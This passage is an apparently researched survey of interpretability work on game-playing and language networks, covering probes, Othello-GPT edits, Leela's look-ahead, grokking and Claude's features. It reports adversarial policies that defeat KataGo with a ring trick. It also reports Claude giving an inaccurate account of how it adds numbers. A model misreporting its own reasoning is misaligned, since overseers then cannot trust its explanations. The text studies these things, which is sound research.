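Some concepts behaved differently. For example, detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move requires looking a move ahead. Probes predicted this more accurately the deeper they were in the network, so later layers probably continue to work on threats. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero was still getting stronger, so it may have replaced Stockfish's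 formulas with something more useful. But a linear probe would give the same result if the information were still there in a form the probe couldn't detect.

The largest errors of one probe, which tried to reproduce Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of AlphaZero's trained network, point to a difference between the two programs. These errors included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the programs' search methods explain this. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation formula can ignore the coming capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate what follows. On that explanation, the probe's scores differed from Stockfish's because AlphaZero's network had already taken the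 coming capture into account.

### The order in which concepts appeared

A high probe score leaves open how a concept relates to the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure and tried to predict the network's estimate of the result, v, from the human concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The list c contains a position's concept values, and tanh keeps the answer between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When the researchers used only the differences in piece counts, the weights moved towards the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Together with the probes and the network's opening moves, these weights give a rough timetable.

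| Training steps | What changed in AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict its evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, but only slightly |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | It learns most of what it will learn about material |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | It rapidly adopts standard opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight, and probe scores for many concepts rise sharply |
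| After 128,000 | Its piece values are close to the accepted ones |

The order resembles that of a chess course, with the value of the pieces first and attacks on the king later. AlphaZero's openings developed less like human ones. At first it gave all 20 of White's legal first moves about the same probability, and over time it narrowed them down. Recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and became more varied over five centuries. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records mostly cover fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner.

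They also trained the network again from different random starting parameters. The weights of the human concepts in the evaluation are averages over three such runs, so the timetable doesn't depend on a single run. Preferences for particular moves were less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many experts now think Black can equally well move the rook's pawn or bring out the king's knight (the Berlin defence). Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. No run gave its less preferred reply of the two more than 8 per cent. The Dreyfus brothers had worried that networks with the same training could respond quite differently to the same case. These runs did, though in a position where the choice probably makes little difference to the result.

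Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper and world champion from 2000 to 2007, judged AlphaZero's progress from its games before seeing the other results. In these games, versions from different points in training played each other, with 100 games for each pairing.

| Versions, by training steps | Later version's results | Kramnik's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version judges material crudely and loses pieces in complex exchanges. The later one has a solid grasp of it. |
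| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version judges king safety better. The earlier one underestimates its opponent's attacks and overestimates its own. |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses (as published, though these add up to 80) | The later version can tell much better which attacks will work. It sometimes accepts a sacrifice, defends and wins with the extra material. |

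Kramnik's account fits the timetable well. He worked only from the moves, so the agreement is some evidence that the concepts in the activations are related to how AlphaZero plays. But his account is still one expert's interpretation, in the terms chess players use for any game.

### Go players' comments as labels

Go has no ready-made formulas like Stockfish's for notions such as influence. Tomlin, He and Klein instead used players' written comments in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022). The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

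The researchers picked 30 common Go terms. For each of two networks, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations for a position whether the comment on that position contained each term. One network had learned by imitation from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

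| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a capture that could repeat forever) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Aji | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Opponents (not a Go term) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words as controls, and the probes predicted Go terms significantly better than these words. The probes also did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy. But for ELF OpenGo, they predicted only "pincer" better than the control word "opponents". The researchers think that such control words tend to occur alongside certain Go concepts. If so, a probe can predict a word from activations that have no special connection with its meaning.

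The networks may have had the concept "alive" despite its low scores, because reviewers often leave out what both players can see and mention things that never happened in the game. To get cleaner labels, Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. The average AUC for these patterns was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words.

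Probes predicted the patterns best from early layers and most of the words best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers contain more abstract concepts, like those in the comments. They may be right, or it may be that reviewers often write about which move to play, and the later layers are closest to the network's choice of move.

Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to predict. The imitation network often misplayed them, and AlphaGo Zero had also been slow to learn them. The rule for ladders marks only moves that start or continue the chase, not whether the chase will succeed. The rule for eyes accepts any empty area surrounded by stones of one colour, which as written would include false eyes. A probe could match both rules perfectly without showing that the network can tell a working ladder from a failing one, or a real eye from a false one.

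### Hex, Othello and the choice of labels

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board made of hexagons. According to Tomlin and colleagues, Forde and colleagues trained linear probes on an AlphaZero agent for Hex and also ran behavioural tests to see whether the agent "understands" the concepts. One Hex concept is the bridge, in which two of a player's stones share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other and keep the stones connected. Combining the methods is useful for a concept like this because a probe might detect bridges in the activations, while a behavioural test would show whether the agent makes the connecting move when an opponent intrudes.

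Later work by the same group found that the tree search arrived at concepts before the network had learned to encode them. This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to imitate the results of the search. The final layers best encoded concepts for short-term planning in the endgame, while the middle layers best encoded concepts for long-term planning.

More recent studies have used probes on other games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) examines Othello-GPT and cites earlier findings that the network's deeper layers contain increasingly accurate information about the board.

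Othello-GPT also shows that a probe's success can depend on the researcher's choice of labels. The network had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, and got high error rates. Non-linear probes worked much better. As Freeborn points out, they failed on a network with random weights, so they were not simply working out the board themselves. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move. The first linear probes did poorly because getting from "mine" to "black" also requires allowing for whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't express that combination as a weighted sum.

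### From readable to used

These studies give good evidence that game-playing networks contain easily extracted information about many human concepts. The probes worked on positions outside their training data, which is part of what Millikan's same-tracking requires. It is harder to show that a network's concept is the same as the human one. *How GPT learns layer by layer* warns that linear probes don't separate overlapping features, so a probe for whether a group is alive may partly be measuring the group's size.

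Human concepts also cover only part of what AlphaZero computes. McGrath and colleagues searched for recurring patterns without using any labels, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that people don't yet have.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between reading a concept such as *cat* from a network and reading a whole proposition, such as that the cat sat on the mat. Predicting the word "alive" in a comment does not reveal which group is alive. The Othello probes come closer to reading propositions because each concerns a particular square, but researchers have to train a separate probe for every proposition, so they can find only those they thought of in advance. Evans's generality constraint requires more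 than a collection of such readings, because the network would have to apply the same internal representation of "alive" to different groups.

A network may also contain information that it never uses. Beckmann and Queloz present a sceptic's comparison with a climate model, in which someone could find jet streams in the numbers, but nobody would conclude that the model understands them. AlphaZero may contain an example of unused information. Probes could predict Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which compares different combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last one, and the score had almost no weight in predicting the network's evaluation. The network may use this information to compute something else, or the information may be a by-product that affects nothing.

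Even a large weight on a concept does not prove that the network uses it. Mobility might help to predict AlphaZero's evaluation because the network relies on it, or only because players with a winning position usually have mobile pieces. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation. To find out whether a network uses a concept that a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's moves change as predicted.

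## What happens when internal concepts are changed

To intervene on a concept, researchers change the activations that carry it while the network processes a position, leaving the weights and the input unchanged. If the concept accompanies the network's answer but doesn't help produce it, the answer should stay the same.

To show that a network uses a concept, researchers need to predict which new answer changing the concept should produce, or show that similar changes elsewhere in the network have much less effect. A change in the output isn't enough, because damage to almost any part of a network makes it perform worse.

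### Editing Othello-GPT's board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because the disc there may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

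In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The lists of moves didn't include the rules or show which squares are neighbours, yet the trained network's first choice was illegal in 0.01 per cent of new positions, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

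Their nonlinear probes could read the colour of each square from the trained network with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent for an untrained one. To test whether the network used this information, they edited that information inside the network. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line.

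Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network by choosing a disc and adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output switched to the opposite colour. They left the list of moves in the input unchanged. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because activations from earlier in the game still carried the old information. Then they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top eight and the legal moves missing from them.

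Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 after it. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move predicted and one for the legal move it displaced, so 0.12 errors amounts to about six wrong moves per hundred positions. The researchers also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average after the edit was 0.06. The network could not have met those boards in training, so it must have been applying something it had learned about how discs make moves legal.

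Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, simplified the edit. They used the linear probes for "mine" and "yours", which reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. This way of recording the board suits the task, since the same rule then decides what is legal whoever is to move. It also allowed the researchers to change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations:

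x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction the probe found for "mine" on that square, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the network's representation of the board. The researchers also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour, and subtracting it partly undid the colour change.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
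|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtract the "just changed colour" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

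The simpler edit, adding one fixed direction to the activations, is more convincing. A procedure that keeps adjusting activations until a flexible probe's output changes might happen to make an unrelated change that also affects the moves. This is much less likely when adding a single fixed direction produces the same result.

The edits can also show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the network's record of one square at a time and measured how far the probability of its preferred move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as would be expected if it had learned something about good play. According to Hills, a person who understands must draw a conclusion from the right reason. Othello-GPT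 can't state why a move is legal, but its predictions do depend on that reason.

The result doesn't seem limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello games and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

### Many local rules

These edits establish that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but they don't show how it works the board out or that it always needs it. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct list of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the order was sometimes reversed, and more often towards the end. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has enemy discs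 around it. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses at least two methods to find legal moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network computes the state of the board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. An invented example is the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, C4 is theirs and B4 is occupied, then B4 is now theirs. This rule is always correct because it is one case of the general rule about trapping discs. A person who knows the general rule needs no others, but the network would need separate versions for other squares and other lengths of line. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact general method.

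One reader replied that local rules might be close to the best that a network of this design can do. A programmer would write a loop that updates the board after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT can't run such a loop within its eight layers, so its use of local rules reflects its design as much as the quality of its learning.

### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaGo's programmers supplied the search that looks ahead. In Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, the network appears to have learned to look ahead to some extent itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network with the search switched off, which still had a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

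In one puzzle, White wins by sacrificing a knight on the square g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the sacrifice because similar sacrifices often work. If it looks ahead, however, it should also represent the rook's later arrival on h4, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that representation. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with only those for h4.

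Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since the latter might not need look-ahead. This left 22,500. For each one, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but made little difference to the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position, a method called activation patching.

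The table shows how far the probability of the correct move would fall if it started at 50 per cent. The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, such as the rook move to h4.

| Intervention | Effect on the correct first move |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations for the square the third move goes to (layer 10) | Falls to 13% on average |
| Replace those for whichever unrelated square matters most (layer 10) | Falls to about 37% on average |
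| Cut one link from the third move's square to the first move's square (layer 12) | Falls to 18% or less in over a tenth of puzzles |
| Cut the links that trace what the piece could do from its future square | Falls to 18% or less in 60% of puzzles |

The third intervention zeroes one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. This had a much larger effect than zeroing all 4,095 others in the same component. The fourth intervention blocks components that pass information along the legal moves of one type of piece. Blocking the "rook" components at h4 should prevent Leela from registering that a rook there gives checkmate. Blocking the components for other pieces made little difference.

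A probe could also predict the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy from the trained network, compared with 15 per cent from a network with random weights. Together, these results make it hard to explain Leela's play on such puzzles only by how the current position looks.

The puzzles are far from typical chess positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose them to make look-ahead likely. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47 per cent of the puzzles they started from. The effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, likewise found that the link Jenner and colleagues had cut was important when the opponent recaptured at once, but much less so in other patterns of play. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh,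 counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

A network that answers in one pass can carry out a short calculation on the way, so it is too simple to call AlphaGo's networks intuitive and its search deliberate. Nobody has shown that AlphaGo's networks do this, and they have a different design, but their speed isn't evidence that they don't.

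### A correct answer that the network discards

A correct calculation inside the network doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each of Leela's layers straight into the part that produces move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needs only two moves to give mate.

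Repeating the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles gave much the same results. Later moves of the winning line were still present in the activations, and interfering with them still reduced the probability of the correct move. In one mate-in-two position, cutting the single link lowered that probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move Leela chose.

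The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in most cases Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas to measure which kinds of move each layer gives weight to. Early and middle layers give more weight to attack, while the last layers give more to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers pushed the activations near the end of the network away from reducing threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. Pushes in random directions helped far less.

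To test whether training had taught Leela to play this way, the researchers ran the search that produces its training targets on the forgotten puzzles. The search put 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so training would have favoured the winning move if such positions had come up. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary positions, where it is usually sensible. Removing the final layers would be a poor solution, because they make Leela much stronger overall. The full network's rating in the researchers' tournament was 2,268, against 1,670 for the layer before the last.

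The evidence for the cause is less precise than the evidence for look-ahead. Stockfish's formulas are only stand-ins for whatever Leela computes about safety, and the researchers have not identified which components do the overriding. But forgotten puzzles exist whether or not that explanation is right, and a researcher who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would have predicted the wrong move in all of them.

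### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a much smaller network almost completely. They had trained this one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13, so the answer is 13. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

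The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54. During training it learned to place them on circles. One such circle can be pictured as a dial with 113 marks, where each increase of 1 moves the pointer 14 marks. The number 55 puts the pointer at mark 92, since 55 × 14 = 770, or six full turns plus 92 marks. The number 71 puts it at mark 90. Turning the pointer by both amounts brings it to mark 69, which is also the position of 13, since 13 × 14 = 182, or one full turn plus 69 marks.

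The network represents each pointer by the sine and cosine of its angle. It combines two pointers with rules familiar from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle the pointer turns for each step of 1, which is 14/113 of a full turn on the dial above. For 55 and 71, the right-hand side is about 0.39 × 0.29 − (−0.92) × (−0.96), or −0.77, which is the cosine of the angle at mark 69.

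To choose an answer, the network compares this combined angle with the angle of every candidate c. The score cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't. One dial isn't enough, because numbers that are far apart can land on neighbouring marks, as 13 and 21 do on the dial with steps of 14. The network therefore uses five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks, and adds up the scores. The table shows the totals for three candidates if all five dials count equally, which is only roughly true of the network.

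| Step size of the dial | Score for 13 | Score for 14 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed their explanation of how a network does addition by intervening on the network. When they removed the five step sizes that the explanation says it uses, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95 per cent of possible step sizes, it did slightly better. Replacing the network's scores with ones calculated from their formula also improved its results on new sums. This last test is unusually demanding because the formula has to produce the scores in the network's place.

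Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that earlier researchers had found and named "Clock" and "Pizza". Both arrange the numbers in circles, but Pizza combines them in a way unfamiliar to people. You couldn't tell from accuracy alone which method a network had learned.

### From memorising to generalising

The network took time to learn to rotate. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as AlphaGo's early value network had when it memorised its games. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it by accident after leaving a training run going over a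 holiday.

A network that already gets every training example right keeps changing because training also includes weight decay, a steady pressure to keep the weights small. The network can memorise quickly by fitting each sum separately, but this requires large weights. The rotation method takes longer to develop but produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. In these experiments, grokking didn't occur without weight decay or a similar pressure.

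Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by testing the network at many points in training, first with only its five step sizes and then without them. The rotation circuit, the group of components that carries out the method, was growing steadily long before accuracy on new sums rose. In the three phases they describe, the network memorises the sums, then builds the circuit, and finally loses the components that memorised, which is when accuracy on new sums suddenly improves. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers drowns out the general method.

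If this explanation is right and a network ends up with whichever method takes less weight, the outcome should depend on the amount of training data, since memorising a few sums takes little weight. A network that has already generalised should then go back to memorising when researchers continue its training on far fewer examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they call ungrokking, and then observed it.

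Grokking also gives some support to Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as compression. Beckmann and Queloz cite complexity measures, including estimates of description length, that fall as a network begins to generalise. The change is easiest to see in a tiny network learning one exact rule. Go and language have no single formula that would make the cruder methods unnecessary.

### Features and arithmetic in language models

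Language models contain far too many features for researchers to look for each one with its own probe. A layer also appears to store more features than it has units, by using directions that overlap slightly. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features chosen from a very large set of candidates. They then look at which texts activate each candidate most strongly.

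With this method, a team at Anthropic found millions of features in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed it in a picture. Beckmann and Queloz note that the feature activated most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it was specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or famous landmarks in general. The team then fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, a method called steering. The model's responses turned to the bridge whatever the subject, and its answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge.

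Steering shows that the feature affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of a concept than the Othello edits, because a feature that merely promoted the words "Golden Gate Bridge" might have a similar effect, and such a strong push takes the model far outside its normal operation. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc altered the list of legal moves exactly as the rules require. An equally exact test for the bridge might check whether moderate changes to the feature correct or alter answers about the bridge's city, colour and length while leaving other answers alone. Beckmann and Queloz also mention doubts about how features are found, since a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, merge others or pick up statistical accidents.

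A language model can use several mechanisms for one task, such as addition. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when a user asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1.

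The model probably learned that description from the many explanations of addition in its training text. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, it gives a plausible account of a process it has no reliable way to report. The account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95 but is wrong about how the model got there.

Sandmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could read a correct answer from a language model's middle layers, but misleading examples in the prompt caused its last layers to override that answer. They also cite a finding that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm.

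### Whether a mixture can count as grasping a principle

Beckmann and Queloz propose that a network understands a principle when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They don't intend this to be read strictly, since they also expect such circuits to exist alongside cruder mechanisms in the same model. A strict reading would cover the modular-addition network after its memorising components have gone, but hardly any other system described here.

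A strict reading would exclude people too. Someone who understands multiplication remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and a Go professional usually recognises by its shape that a line of four lives, though they can also explain why. We still think they understand the principle, because they can fall back on it when memory fails and use it to correct a mistaken first impression.

Leela fails this last test in the forgotten puzzles. Its look-ahead finds the checkmate, but a general preference for safe moves then outweighs it, even though a forced mate makes safety irrelevant. Nothing in the network makes the more reliable mechanism override the other. A chess player who saw the mate would need a reason to play a quiet move instead, such as doubting their own calculation. The network seems able to work out short forced wins, but with an incomplete grasp of why they matter. The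 full engine does better because its search can recover the winning move given enough time.

Othello-GPT raises a different question, which is whether many local rules, which may all be correct, amount to a grasp of the principle. On Freeborn's account they could, because together they form an internal model that tracks the board and supports reliable prediction. Kvanvig requires a grasp of how pieces of information are connected, so for him the rules would fall short unless something in the network linked the rule for one corner to the matching rule for another. Researchers haven't found such a link, though the network does combine the results of all the rules in a shared record of "mine" and "yours", which it uses to predict legal moves.

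An unfamiliar method doesn't by itself count against understanding. People don't add by rotating pointers, but rotation is an exact way to add on a circle. Claude's second route also relies on the fact that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. The range of cases the general mechanism handles matters more, as does whether it determines the answer when a shortcut would give a different one. Ordinary examples rarely show this because both mechanisms usually give the same result, so the unusual cases in which they disagree are more informative.

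## What failures reveal about a network's grasp of Go

AlphaGo lost only one game to Lee Sedol, the fourth. Lee was playing White, and commentators had started to think his position was hopeless. At move 78 he wedged a stone between black ones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly and never recovered. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Hassabis first said AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well after its mistake at move 79, and came to a "realisation" only at move 87. He then explained that he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

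Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, says in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the program had given move 78 a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. With a probability that low, the search would have spent little time preparing for the move. But the low probability doesn't explain AlphaGo's bad reply, because the search could start from the new position once the move had been played.

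After reviewing the game, Redmond became convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work" (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he was right, AlphaGo still had a good answer at move 79, and an optimistic estimate was reasonable until it played a different move. In that case, its clear errors were that move and the high estimates that followed. The commentator David Ormerod blamed the search, which can neglect a line that later proves decisive. Maddison thought it was hard to say which weakness had lost the game. One loss can't settle this, so researchers have looked for a type of position that strong programs misjudge repeatedly.

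### Rings of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a type in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The researchers trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run any position through KataGo's network, but it could not see the weights.

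Their first attacker won on a technicality by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points under the computer rules. This revealed little about KataGo's judgement of groups. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could lose it the game, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker, which found a more interesting weakness.

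The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures all of it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

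The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits (simulated continuations) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateurs, so it did not win by being good at Go. People can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without help from a computer. Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* reports a match in which Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost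 never lose.

KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In 2026 it played a match against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, who received two extra stones and more time (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Shin won 2–1, apparently without using the ring attack. The best player in the world needed an advantage to beat KataGo by ordinary means, whereas a strong amateur who knows the ring attack can give it a huge advantage and still win.

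Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had trained against neither. These figures probably understate the problem, because the attacker plans for KataGo's replies and the other programs reply differently. People, who can adapt as they play, have used rings to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

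### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive that fails on larger groups. Each of the network's filters covers only a small area, so information about a long chain of stones has to pass along it step by step. If the chain forms a ring, the same information could travel around it and be counted twice, making the group look safer than it is. This could explain the failure, but it hasn't been established.

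Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and the other with a broken one. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (the outputs of individual filters across the board) differed sharply. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels are therefore probably involved in the error, although the comparison doesn't establish what they compute.

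Wu had begun this retraining in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 of its games against one retrained version, even though that version used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and the attacker took turns adapting to each other. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The table shows the results of ring attacks, each by an attacker trained to beat that opponent.

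| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

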